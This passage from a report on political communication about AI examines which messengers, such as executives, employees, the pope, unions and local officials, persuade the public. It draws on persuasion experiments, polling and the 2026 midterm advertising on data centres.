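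The same reasoning can be written as odds:

odds of danger after a warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if the product is dangerous ÷ chance of a warning if it is safe)

Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's AI is dangerous. She thinks the company's CEO would warn the public 30% of the time if it were dangerous and 5% of the time if it were safe, because a needless warning would lose him customers. His warning multiplies the odds of danger by six, which raises her estimate to 86%. But if she thinks warnings attract investors, she might expect him to give one 25% of the time even if the AI were safe. The same warning would then raise her estimate only to 55%.

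The numbers are invented, but they show why the accusation of marketing is so effective. It lets critics weaken a warning without disputing anything in it.

### When only the name changes

Experiments that change only the name attached to a message can show whether a trusted name makes it more persuasive, which surveys of trust can't. In an experiment on AI and the environment, Brodeur and colleagues attributed some texts to a scientific study or a scientist and others to a news article.

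The source made a statistically significant difference to one outcome. A positive text from scientists made people prefer an AI-enabled fridge slightly more than the same text from the news did (by 9 points on a scale from −100 to 100). The experiment measured 14 outcomes with both positive and negative texts, and chance alone would produce about one significant difference in those 28 comparisons.

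For thermostats, the scientists' text moved preferences by 15 points, which was clearly significant, and the news text moved them by 7, which just missed the usual threshold. The difference between the two effects, which is what matters when choosing a speaker, was not significant, so these results don't show that the scientists were more persuasive.

Speakers may still matter despite this result. Readers saw only a phrase such as "according to a recent scientific study" or "according to a recent news article", with no name, face or list of qualifications. The news articles also reported scientists' work, so both versions relied on the same expertise, and neither source had anything obvious to gain. The advertising group can therefore learn very little from the experiment about choosing between a scientist and a company chief, who differ mostly in what they have to gain.

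Brodeur and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Hafner, Elmes and Read with a stronger contrast between messengers. It used four messengers, who varied in knowledge and trustworthiness, to encourage people to choose efficient heating. Again, the content mattered but the messenger did not. Hewitt and colleagues also found that no type of speaker worked reliably better in the campaign advertisements they studied.

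Other research has found that the source matters, at least for a while. In a 1951 study, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss had students read the same articles under different names. An article on atomic submarines, for example, was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Trusted names changed more opinions at first, but the advantage had disappeared four weeks later, apparently because people remembered the argument and forgot who had made it.

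A 2010 meta-analysis by Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel found that a credible source made more difference when people were forming a new opinion than when they already had one. Many people are still forming opinions about AI agents or mandatory testing, and far fewer about taxes, so the choice of speaker may matter more than usual for AI. If so, it should matter less each year as people make up their minds.

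### Whom people will ever hear

Most people don't hear about AI from the speakers the public trusts most. In the Bryson Gillette survey, people's main sources of information about AI were social media, traditional news and science communicators. A university researcher reaches most of the public only if a journalist, a science communicator or someone on social media quotes her.

Most Americans would like to hear more from scientists. In the Wisconsin survey, 57% thought scientists should take an active role in policy debates about scientific issues, but only 31% thought scientists enjoy interacting with the public. Talks to interested audiences, such as the one studied in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, reach too few people to change that impression.

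Company chiefs get much more free coverage. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Some respondents probably exaggerated, but few scientific papers would come close to that figure.

A less persuasive speaker can change public opinion more by reaching more people. Suppose a scientist's warning increases support for a law by 4 points among people who hear it, and a chief executive's increases it by 1. If press coverage brings the scientist's warning to 2% of the public and the chief executive's to 69%, the scientist raises overall support by 0.08 points and the chief executive raises it by about 0.7.

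The advertising group is paying for airtime, so its viewers will see whichever speaker it picks. It can therefore choose the one who persuades them most. A group with no money for airtime might do better with the chief, even if people trust him less.

Surveys of trust also reflect how well known a speaker is. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 90% of adults had heard of ChatGPT but only 51% had heard of Anthropic's Claude. In an August survey of Americans aged 18 to 34, 31% trusted Sam Altman to act responsibly on AI, compared with 24% for Dario Amodei, according to TechSpot. Amodei is known for his warnings, so his lower figure could mean that warning people doesn't earn their trust, but it could also mean that many respondents had never heard of him.

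### Executives who warn about their own products

Critics of AI company chiefs who warn of catastrophe think the warnings are a form of advertising. A chief who says his AI could threaten civilisation is also telling investors that it is extremely powerful. He may also want rules that his company can afford but smaller rivals can't. Talking about future disasters may make him look responsible while his company is being sued over present harms.

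Defenders reply that these warnings are unlikely to be marketing, because they give regulators a reason to restrict the company and customers a reason to avoid it. The warnings also tend to come from people who had worried about AI for years before they had anything to sell.

The head of an AI company may sincerely fear his own technology and also notice that saying so helps him raise money, so it is more useful to consider his claims separately. Saying that the technology is dangerous is partly against his interest. Saying that his company is the one to trust with it is entirely in his interest, and saying what the rules should look like may be too. Viewers could reasonably give the first claim more weight than the other two, even though he makes all three in the same speech.

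A company's costly actions are better evidence than its chief executive's statements, but even they can be ambiguous. According to TechSpot, OpenAI said it was slowing the release of its Astra model because of the model's "critical" cyber capabilities. A delay costs the company money, but the explanation also advertises the model's capabilities to potential customers.

Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans is a clearer case of a company acting against its own interest, because the government blacklisted it for refusing. Slingshot Strategies found that the refusal drew praise across party lines, and some respondents took the blacklisting as proof that Anthropic was right. This fits the theory about speaking against one's interest, but the praise was for a decision about surveillance and weapons, so the same people may not believe Anthropic's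 chief executive about extinction.

#### Employees

An employee who resigns seems to have less to gain from warning about AI than a chief executive who stays. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit and wrote that the companies were gambling with people's lives. He insisted that his post wasn't a marketing ploy, but some commentators were unconvinced, according to Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*. The marketing accusation is weaker against him because he had given up the job that depended on the company's success. Critics could still suspect that he wanted attention or had a grudge.

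An open letter reduces that suspicion, since one person's grudge can't explain several signatures. AI company employees published such a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in July 2026. Current employees know the most recent systems and risk annoying their employer by speaking. But the company pays them, so they share some of its chief's interests. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, The Straits Times reported. A listener might wonder why he stays, and he would need a convincing answer before appearing in an advertisement.

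A speaker's motives matter only when people can't check the facts. An employee's sincerity or a company chief's desire for publicity doesn't determine whether a claim is true. Outsiders can examine the evidence of the Hugging Face attack, so it matters much less whether someone describing it is marketing. A script that describes the attack relies less on the speaker's word than one that only predicts a catastrophe.

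### Whether the 2026 warnings changed opinion

Amodei published an essay on 12 September 2026 calling for companies to slow the AI race, and Altman and Elon Musk supported the idea. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, took a Politico poll from the same month as a sign that most Americans believed AI leaders' warnings. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from six days after the essay, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is close to what Amodei asked for. But a single poll can't show what people would have said a month earlier.

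Stable polls also don't prove that nobody listened. In the surveys behind Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI barely changed over four years of warnings: 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. But the last survey ended on 28 June, before the employees' letter and Amodei's essay, so it couldn't have measured their effect.

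A steady total can also hide people changing their minds in opposite directions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed the same 1,241 people in early spring and summer 2026. The share expecting AI to harm the country barely moved, from 42% to 39%, but the correlation between people's first and second answers was only 0.64. Some of the inconsistency is carelessness or uncertainty about which answer to choose. Some may be real change, since a warning that alarms one person and irritates another can leave the total the same.

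The level of concern should also be compared with what it would have been without the warnings. People might have grown more comfortable with AI as they used it more, in which case a flat line would mean something was keeping them worried. Pew's question also doesn't measure whether people who were already more concerned than excited became more worried or started supporting a law.

Opinion did change on other measures. Gallup (2026) found that the share of people who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, and in Annenberg's panel, opposition to new local data centres rose by 12 points in four months. Neither rise shows that warnings worked, since people had plenty of other news about AI.

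The Reuters/Ipsos poll, which came after the essay, found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives the poll's margin of error as 3 points, but the margin for a change between two polls is larger, at nearly 4 points if the August sample was about the same size. The rise could therefore be chance. If it was real, it couldn't be attributed to the essay alone, because Coxon's resignation and other events also happened between the two polls.

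A pollster who was already interviewing people when Amodei's essay came out could get a better estimate of its effect by comparing respondents from the two days before with similar respondents from the two days after. This would exclude the effect of most other news. The poll could still miss an effect on officials, who may have been the readers Amodei most wanted to reach.

### Gaining one audience and losing another

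In 2024, Republicans scored OpenAI's reputation one point higher than Democrats did. By May 2026 the gap between the parties was 12 points, according to Axios (2026). Anyone who chose Altman as a speaker in 2024 because he appealed to both parties would have needed to reconsider by 2026. Anthropic came 15th of the 100 companies in the same ranking, and companies with narrower gaps between the parties generally scored higher.

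When Engagious tested warnings from Altman, Amodei and Musk in its focus groups, they convinced liberals more than conservatives, even though these scores might suggest using a company chief to warn Republicans. This may be because people who like AI companies see little reason to fear their products, while people who distrust the companies are ready to believe the products are dangerous. If so, a chief's warning works best on people who don't trust him, which a survey experiment could check by asking separately whether viewers trust the speaker and whether they believe the warning.

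Averages can hide differences between parties. Suppose one speaker raises support for a law by 6 points among Democrats and lowers it by 4 among Republicans, while another raises it by 1 point in both parties. If the parties are equal in size, both speakers have an average effect of 1 point. A group that needs votes from both parties in Congress should choose the second speaker, and a candidate in a Democratic primary should choose the first.

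Two speakers with opposite audiences might also appear together. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the United States and China to agree to ban superintelligence, and compared such talks to Ronald Reagan's negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, agreed with the comparison, Interia reports, but wants to start with sanctions that cut off China's supply of AI chips. The two could probably read the same description of the danger, but the group would have trouble writing a proposed response that both would accept.

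## Trusted intermediaries outside the AI field

The case for the pastor, the last of the advertising group's three possible speakers, draws on an old theory about how people form opinions.

### The two-step theory

In 1940, Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet studied how a presidential campaign affected voters in Erie County, Ohio. They interviewed 600 people every month from May to November, and three other groups of 600 less often. On an average day, more people talked about the election than heard a major speech or read about it. The researchers suggested that ideas flow "from radio and print to opinion leaders" and from them to people who follow the news less closely. An opinion leader could be a priest or a mayor, or just a neighbour who reads the papers.

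Elihu Katz reviewed the later research in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957) and thought it largely supported the theory. But the Ohio study had relied on people to identify themselves as influential, so he and Lazarsfeld asked 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, who had influenced them and then tried to interview those people. The women others consulted about fashion were usually not the ones they consulted about politics. A pastor whose congregation asks him about marriage may have little influence on what its members think of AI.

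Some of the early evidence has since weakened. A famous study found that doctors with many professional contacts prescribed a new antibiotic sooner, apparently because colleagues influenced them. In 2001, Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien added data on the drug companies' marketing, and the apparent effect of colleagues disappeared.

The theory is also a poor argument for putting a pastor on television, where nearly all the viewers are strangers to him. Suppose a sermon could raise support for a law by 5 points among the 400 people in his church, and a television advertisement could raise it by half a point among 400,000 viewers. The sermon would win over 20 people and the advertisement 2,000. A campaign that relies on intermediaries speaking to people they know would therefore need many of them, in this case 100 pastors to match one advertisement.

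### Experiments on climate and health

Television weather presenters are a popular example because viewers see them every day and many people who distrust climate scientists like them. In a 2020 study, Irina Feygina and colleagues randomly assigned 1,200 local news viewers in Chicago and Miami to watch either three short weather reports or three short reports on how climate change affected their area, all delivered by a well-known presenter from their own city. Viewers of the climate reports became more likely to think that climate change was happening, that people caused it and that it was harming their community. The experiment shows that presenters can teach viewers about climate change, but not that they do it better than scientists, because every participant watched a presenter.

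Marcella Alsan, Owen Garrick and Grant Graziani compared messengers by randomly assigning Black men in Oakland, California, to a Black or non-Black doctor and offering them free preventive care. When the men first chose services, they had seen only a photograph of their doctor, and the doctor's race made little difference. After talking with their doctor, men with a Black doctor were about 20 percentage points more likely to have a diabetes test. Only 14 doctors took part, so some of the gap may have come from their individual personalities. But the difference between the results for the photograph and the conversation is another reason to doubt that a pastor's face in an advertisement would achieve what the pastor could in person.

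Doctors can sometimes influence people's behaviour without meeting them. Before Thanksgiving and Christmas in 2020, Emily Breza and colleagues showed millions of Facebook users short videos in which doctors and nurses asked people to stay at home. They randomly chose which counties saw more of the videos. Travel before the holidays fell by about one percentage point, and infections in the targeted postcodes fell by 3.5%.

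Many of the same researchers then tested videos of doctors and nurses promoting vaccination on 17.8 million users in the United States and 11.5 million in France. They found no effect, and the American trial was large enough to rule out an increase in first doses of even 0.16 points. By then the Omicron variant was spreading, and most people who were still unvaccinated had probably made up their minds. Staying at home for one weekend was also an easier request than getting vaccinated.

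Religious identity can make an expert more persuasive to a religious audience. In 2021, James Chu, Sophia Pink and Robb Willer gave 1,765 unvaccinated American Christians an endorsement of the COVID-19 vaccines from Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health. Some also learned that Collins and many other medical experts were religious, and this group trusted medical experts more and was more willing to get vaccinated. An AI scientist who belongs to a church might therefore be a better choice for a Christian audience than a secular scientist or a pastor who knows nothing about AI, though this is only an analogy from vaccines.

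Whether an intermediary likes to talk also matters. In more than 500 villages in Haryana, India, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues sent reminders about children's vaccinations to a few people in each village and asked them to spread the word. About 22% more children got vaccinated each month in villages where neighbours had named these people as good at spreading news than in villages where the researchers had picked them at random. Choosing people because neighbours trusted them didn't clearly help. A campaign that recruits the most respected person in town may therefore get someone who rarely passes on news.

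Hafner and colleagues also found no detectable effect of the messenger in an experiment on home heating. Together, these studies suggest that an intermediary can help most when she talks directly to people who haven't yet decided.

### Pope Leo XIV

The most prominent intermediary on AI is Pope Leo XIV. Soon after his election, he said he chose his name partly after Leo XIII, who wrote about workers in the industrial revolution, according to Angelus News' *Leo's encyclical on AI is coming* (2026). He later told 16,000 young Catholics in Indianapolis not to ask AI to do their homework. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope Leo issues 1st encyclical* (2026), on 25 May 2026 he published *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on church teaching) that contrasts building another Tower of Babel with rebuilding Jerusalem. The encyclical covers monopolies, unemployment, autonomous weapons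 and children's safety online, according to Mint's *'Orwell foretold in 1984'*.

Leo can speak with authority to Catholics about what work is for, how to treat children and who should answer for a killing in war, but he has less authority on economics or computer science. Blake Scholl, who runs an aircraft company, replied that technological revolutions destroy some jobs and create others, and Leo is no better placed than Scholl to predict which effect will be larger. Leo also wrote that AI systems don't understand what they produce, a claim that philosophers and computer scientists dispute. He would be an awkward choice to read the extinction script, because he says people shouldn't see AI as a force hostile to humanity, according to Engadget's *Pope Leo calls for AI to serve humanity and not concentrate power*.

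His statements about AI are popular even when people don't know he made them. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, showed people statements about AI without saying who had made them.

| Author of the statement | What it says | Voters who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
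| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against working people and serves a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | AI will bring enormous gains through faster science | 38% |
| David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI | America must cut red tape so its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

Because the names were hidden, this tested the messages and can't show whether the pope adds anything as a messenger. The pope also called for very little, since few people would argue that AI's builders should lack moral discernment, whereas Hawley made an accusation. To measure the pope's influence, researchers could show the same sentence with his name, with a bishop's name or with no name. Detecting a rise from 60% to 65% would take about 1,470 people per version.

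The Instagram account Saint Hoax posted about Pope Leo's encyclical to more than 3 million followers with the caption "Love my woke pope (I'm not even Catholic)", according to AP's *‘Love my woke pope’* (2026). This added a step to the two-step flow, since many people heard about the encyclical from a meme account that had picked it up from the news. Isabel Thurston, a 27-year-old comedian in Boston, told AP that Leo was the first world leader she knew of to make such a big announcement about AI. In Washington, Catholic policy experts told Flores (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*, that the encyclical was shaping discussions about child safety and protections for workers. However, these experts have an interest in believing the encyclical is influential, and Congress was already discussing both issues.

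Leo's popularity is easier to measure than his influence on people's views of AI. A poll taken just after the encyclical put his net favourability 54 points above President Trump's, according to National Catholic Reporter's *Poll finds pope has high favorability rating after AI encyclical* (2026). But Trump and Leo had been arguing about war in Iran, and some Republicans had turned against the pope. Pew Research Center's *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably* (2026) found that unfavourable views of him rose from 6% in August 2025 to 22% by early June 2026 among Catholic Republicans, and from 2% to 5% among Catholic Democrats. Most Catholic Republicans (72%) still viewed him favourably, but a campaign that uses his name on AI also becomes associated with his dispute with Trump over Iran.

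Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on climate change shows how relying on a trusted outside messenger can go wrong. Nan Li and colleagues compared national surveys from before and after its release. Liberals who had heard of the encyclical were more concerned about climate change than other liberals, while conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics who knew about it also considered Francis less credible on the subject. These findings are correlations. In a separate experiment, Americans who saw a photograph of Francis were somewhat more likely to see climate change as a moral issue. The pope may have persuaded some people that climate change was a moral question without changing their position on it.

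### Unions, teachers, parents, officers and creators

Experiments on AI have mostly compared other kinds of messenger. Brodeur and colleagues compared scientists with the news. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) covers an April 2026 experiment in which 635 Chinese adults saw information from AI itself, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or popular science influencers. Only about 106 people saw each source, so the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences. Neither study included a pastor, a teacher or a union official, so the case for using the people below as messengers about AI rests mainly on analogy and on what those people know.

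**Unions** can explain what AI is doing in a particular workplace and what a contract could do about it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA won rules on consent for digital copies of performers after its 2023 strike. There is some evidence that members listen to their unions. Sung Eun Kim and Yotam Margalit found that when the United Auto Workers stopped opposing a trade deal with South Korea, its members' views moved in the same direction. But only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union. Employers will also say that a union opposes AI to protect its members' jobs, which is true and part of a union's purpose. Union representatives also have no special authority on whether AI could escape human control.

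**Teachers and parents' groups** can reach parents who don't follow politics. Engagious found widespread concern about AI's effects on children's education and development, and its participants didn't believe that AI would be an endlessly patient tutor. A teacher can describe pupils who hand in fluent essays they can't explain, though she can't tell from one classroom whether AI has made children across the country worse at writing.

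**Bereaved parents** have had unusually direct access to lawmakers. In September 2025, Matthew Raine, Adam's father, and Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, testified to a Senate subcommittee about their sons' conversations with chatbots. They know what their sons wrote and what the chatbots replied, but not how common such deaths are or necessarily which rule would have prevented them. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. About 80% of Americans already want Congress to make AI companies liable for harm to children, according to Toscano and Stone, so such testimony can probably do more to make the issue urgent than to change opinions. Campaigners should also consider how painful it is for a parent to tell the story again for an advertisement.

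**Military and security figures** may reach conservatives who would ignore an activist. They can speak about autonomous weapons, hacking and how armed forces test equipment before relying on it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* while saying he doubted AI would cause extinction. His endorsement is useful for a sceptical audience because he recommends precautions against an outcome he considers unlikely. But his experience doesn't extend to the labour market, and retired officers often work for defence companies, some of which sell AI.

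**Local officials** matter most as messengers about data centres, because they know the water supply and zoning rules and have to answer to residents at meetings. Many local policymakers surveyed in 2022 and 2023 felt underprepared to make decisions about AI. Some have also signed confidentiality agreements with data-centre developers, so they cannot tell residents what they know.

**Online creators** reach young people who watch little news. Kirill Chmel, Eunji Kim, John Marshall and colleagues encouraged Americans under 46 to follow progressive-minded creators for several months. Per video, creators who rarely discussed politics were at least as persuasive as those who discussed it often. An illustrator with a following could probably explain how AI has affected her commissions better than a campaign could. She would be a much weaker source on how companies test their models, unless she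 had interviewed someone who does that testing.

### What intermediaries give up

An intermediary nearly always simplifies. Leo's encyclical is about 42,300 words long in English, and its most shared idea was that people should "disarm" AI. Simplifying can also help a message spread. In Indonesia, Vivi Alatas and colleagues arranged for celebrities to send tweets about vaccination and partly randomized the wording and timing. People shared tweets more when they could see that a celebrity had written them, but less when the tweets cited a source. A creator who leaves out the evidence for a claim about AI may therefore reach more people but give them less reason to believe it. The campaign can't easily correct her, because followers want to hear her own words.

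Independence is harder for an intermediary to regain than to keep. In 2025, the American Federation of Teachers announced a $23 million training academy for teachers with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The academy may well teach good habits, but a parent who hears the union praise a chatbot can now wonder whether the money influenced it. The pope raised a similar question by presenting his encyclical alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. People who distrust AI companies might have trusted the encyclical more if Olah had not appeared with him, though nothing suggests that Anthropic influenced the text, and inviting an AI researcher was a sensible way to learn about AI.

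Undisclosed payment, such as the money creators reportedly received to warn about China, is worse than disclosed payment because followers can't adjust for a payment they don't know about. Disclosure protects them even if it makes the message less effective. A campaign could also pay for a creator's time and travel and let her reach her own conclusion, but it would have to accept that she might decide the campaign is wrong.

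### Choosing someone to tell rural parents about a rule

Suppose a state requires companies to get a parent's permission before anyone under 16 can use an AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. A state agency wants rural parents to understand the rule and is considering asking a paediatrician, a school principal or a technology journalist to explain it.

These parents may be hard to reach through AI experts. Bryson Gillette found that 29% of rural adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, compared with one in five adults overall. Many parents may also be unfamiliar with AI companions, as 19% of voters nationally told Toscano and Stone they were.

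| | Paediatrician | School principal | Technology journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | High on children's health, and parents have met her | Parents know him, though some may be in dispute with the school | Some adults trust independent technology journalists on AI, but few of these parents know him |
| Reach | Families who come in, and some rural counties have no paediatrician | Nearly every family with a child at the school | Mostly people who already follow technology |
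| Knowledge | Can recognise a child who is withdrawn or at risk of self-harm | Sees how pupils behave, but doesn't know the products | Knows the products and how children might get around the rule |
| Independence | Usually has no stake in AI | A public employee whose school may buy AI software | Strong, as long as the agency doesn't pay him or approve his article |

The agency can turn this into a rough estimate. Imagine 1,000 parents over three months. The paediatrician sees 200 of them and has time to mention the rule to 100, of whom 60 understand it. The principal emails 900, of whom 360 read the email and 126 understand the rule. The journalist's article reaches 50, of whom 35 understand it. These numbers are invented, but the agency could replace them with figures from the clinic's appointments, the school's email records and a short quiz.

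On these figures, the principal is the best choice, even though the smallest share of his readers would understand the message. The agency could improve his email by testing drafts on parents. If half the readers understood it instead of 35%, the total would rise from 126 to 180, a gain of 54, nearly as many parents as the paediatrician would add. The paediatrician would still be worth asking, because some parents may need advice that the principal isn't qualified to give. For example, a mother who learns about the rule may check her daughter's phone and find that the girl talks to a companion for five hours a day. The principal's email should tell parents in that situation to call a doctor.

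The agency shouldn't ask the journalist to write on its behalf, because he would lose the independence that makes him useful. It can give him the text of the rule and answer his questions. He may report that children can get around the permission check in two minutes, and the agency would be better off knowing that before the principal emails 900 families.

A family doctor, a 4-H leader (4-H is a youth organisation with many rural members) or the county library might do better than the principal in two situations. If the school has just bought an AI tutoring product from a company that also sells AI companions, parents might suspect that the email is meant to promote or excuse the product. And if the school board is in the middle of a bitter election, some parents will ignore anything the principal sends.

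The agency could also test whether it needs the principal. It would send every family the same email, with either his name or the agency's at the top, chosen at random. If 500 parents in each group answered the quiz, and 35% of those who got the agency's version understood the rule, the test could detect a difference of about 9 points. The agency should also compare how many parents opened each version, because a familiar name may help mostly by getting people to read. If his name made no difference, the agency could send the emails itself, and the principal wouldn't have to deal with the complaints.

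## Whether messages that win in surveys change votes and policy

Suppose the advertising group tests its scripts properly, and the best one raises support for mandatory testing of AI systems by 4 points. In the survey, everyone watched the advertisement and answered questions straight away. To help pass a law, the advertisement has to reach people at home, and its effect has to last for weeks and survive the other side's reply. Some viewers then have to contact their representative, who has to take notice. The table traces the 4-point gain through these steps in a congressional district with 600,000 adults, using invented percentages.

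| Stage | Assumption | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone watches, as in the survey | 4 points more support | 24,000 |
| People see it at home | 40% do | 9,600 |
| They remember it | A quarter of the effect lasts until the vote | 2,400 |
| They hear the reply | Half of what remains survives | 1,200 |
| They act | One in 100 calls | 12 |

Those 12 calls come from people the advertisement persuaded. If 70% of adults in the district already supported testing, getting one in a thousand of them to call would produce 420 calls. When a policy is already popular, as many AI safety rules are, money may be better spent on a script that gives supporters a reason to call, even if it persuades nobody. A survey experiment that measures only opinions would rank that script last.

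### How persuasion fades and how replies cancel it

The best-known evidence that the effects of political advertising fade comes from the 2006 race for governor of Texas. Rick Perry's campaign let the political scientists Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and Daron Shaw randomise when and how heavily it advertised in different media markets, while pollsters telephoned about 1,000 voters a day. Heavy advertising raised Perry's support by several percentage points, but most of that gain had disappeared about a week later.

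Some persuasion lasts longer. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that ten-minute doorstep conversations in Miami reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. This is another reason to value intermediaries who talk to people, although no campaign could hold such conversations with everyone in a state.

The fading of a message's effect is a bigger problem for a campaign about a law than for a candidate's campaign. A candidate knows the election date and can save money for the last two weeks, but a committee may repeatedly postpone its vote on an AI bill, which makes spending harder to time.

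A message's effect also depends on what opponents say and when. Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in experiments that opposing arguments of similar strength tend to cancel out when people hear them together. When people heard them days or weeks apart, most gave more weight to the later one because the effect of the first had faded. A warning about AI in March could therefore have less influence than an advertisement about China in April, even if the warning was stronger.

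Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments, mostly on canvassing, phone calls and post, and estimated that campaign contact has an average effect of about zero on people's choice of candidate in general elections. It did persuade some voters in primaries and ballot measure campaigns, where party labels give less guidance.

### What the 2026 advertisements said

The American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 are the largest field case so far. The ad-tracking firm AdImpact put general-election spending on advertisements about data centres at $173 million, including $140 million by Democrats and $28 million by Republicans (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026, *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war*). That is a lot for one subject, but only about 1.5% of the $11.6 billion that AdImpact expected campaigns to spend over the whole cycle (Marketing Brew, 2026, *Ad spend on data center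 messaging surges ahead of midterms*).

Political advertising about data centres surged late in the midterm campaign. Television advertisements on the subject had cost only $7.6 million by early September, according to MediaPost's *Midterm Spending Surges For Ads Targeting Candidates Supporting Data Centers* (2026). *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026), citing the Absecon Group, reports that more than 700 candidates had run digital advertisements about data centres by the end of that month.

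Political advertisements also became more critical of data centres. Pew Research Center's *On Facebook and Instagram, Political Ads Are Increasingly Critical of Data Centers* (2026) covers 20,751 political advertisements that ran between January and 24 October. An AI model classified them, and its labels matched those of trained people 95% of the time on a sample of 300. The share of advertisements supporting data centres fell from 42% in January to 3% in October, while the share criticising them rose from 31% to 57%. Republican candidates mentioned the subject less often than Democrats but were about as critical when they did.

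Most of this was not about AI risk as the advertising group uses the term. The most common themes in Pew's data were large corporations (30%) and energy use (24%). Sherrod Brown, who won an Ohio Senate seat, ran a thirty-second spot called "Face of Data Centers" about his opponent's links to data centers. Even the Tech Oversight Project based its count of 136 races on terms such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online", and its published list doesn't include "artificial intelligence".

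A few candidates went further. Jon Ossoff, re-elected to the Senate in Georgia, used his victory speech to talk about technology bosses who warn that AI could cause human extinction while they build bunkers, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). He gave that speech after the votes were cast, so the election can't show whether a candidate should talk about extinction.

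It also can't show how well the attacks on data centres would work against a strong reply, because there was almost no such reply. When Axios asked AdImpact for any advertisement that made an openly positive case for data centres, the firm couldn't identify one.

### What voters said afterwards

Post-election surveys seem to contradict each other. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in exit polls. Yet Brent Buchanan of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

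The exit-poll figure and Cygnal's can both be right. A voter who rates issues one at a time can call data centres, petrol prices, health care and the president all major factors, but if she has to pick the one that mattered most, she will probably pick something other than data centres. The exit-poll figure shows that many voters cared about data centres, and Cygnal's shows that few would have changed sides over AI alone.

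Voters' behaviour fits this reading. Most Republicans in the CBS exit polls opposed a data centre in their area but voted Republican anyway. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, people who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics (Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026)). The researchers suggest the issue helped Democrats. It may have, but people who already disliked the president might also have turned against data centres because he promoted them.

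There are plenty of other explanations for the Democratic victory. The pollster J.L. Partners attributed about 70% of the swing to turnout, mostly because Trump's 2024 voters stayed at home, as Yeni Şafak's *Over a third of Trump’s 2024 voters skipped midterms* (2026) reports. A third of voters chose the economy or the cost of living as their main issue, and no other issue got more than 9%. Among people who voted for a Democratic House candidate, 98% disapproved of Trump's presidency, according to Scripps News' *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory*. (That survey asked people to choose the nation's top issue from a list of six, and AI wasn't on it.)

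Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026), a survey of 3,000 midterm voters by a progressive polling group, found a 48-point margin in favor of more regulation to protect against AI's risks. Respondents had to choose between a progressive position and a conservative one, so the margin measures which they preferred, not whether AI affected their vote.

#### Local ballot measures

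Local ballot measures are better evidence because people voted on the issue itself and the results became policy. The side opposing data centres won 40 of 41 contests. Mills reports that voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed development and rejected 13 that would have helped it. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

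The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives these results less weight in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), noting that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning and approval rules. Votes were also presumably held only where someone already objected to a data centre. Still, these factors alone can hardly explain 40 successes out of 41. A concern that ranks last nationally can decide a local vote when it is the only issue on the ballot.

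A town can block a building but can't require a company in California to test its models, which is a problem for someone worried about catastrophe.

### Why funded winners don't show that a message worked

Two super PAC networks with opposite aims both claimed success. Leading the Future, which wants light national regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit published its count. Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 candidates it backed won.

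The campaigns' win rates, 85% for light regulation and 59% for strict regulation, don't show which message was more persuasive. Leading the Future, on the light-regulation side, put much of its money into safe seats, where its candidates would have won without it. A donor might sensibly back a certain winner to have a friend in Congress. Sledge calculated shortly before the vote that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

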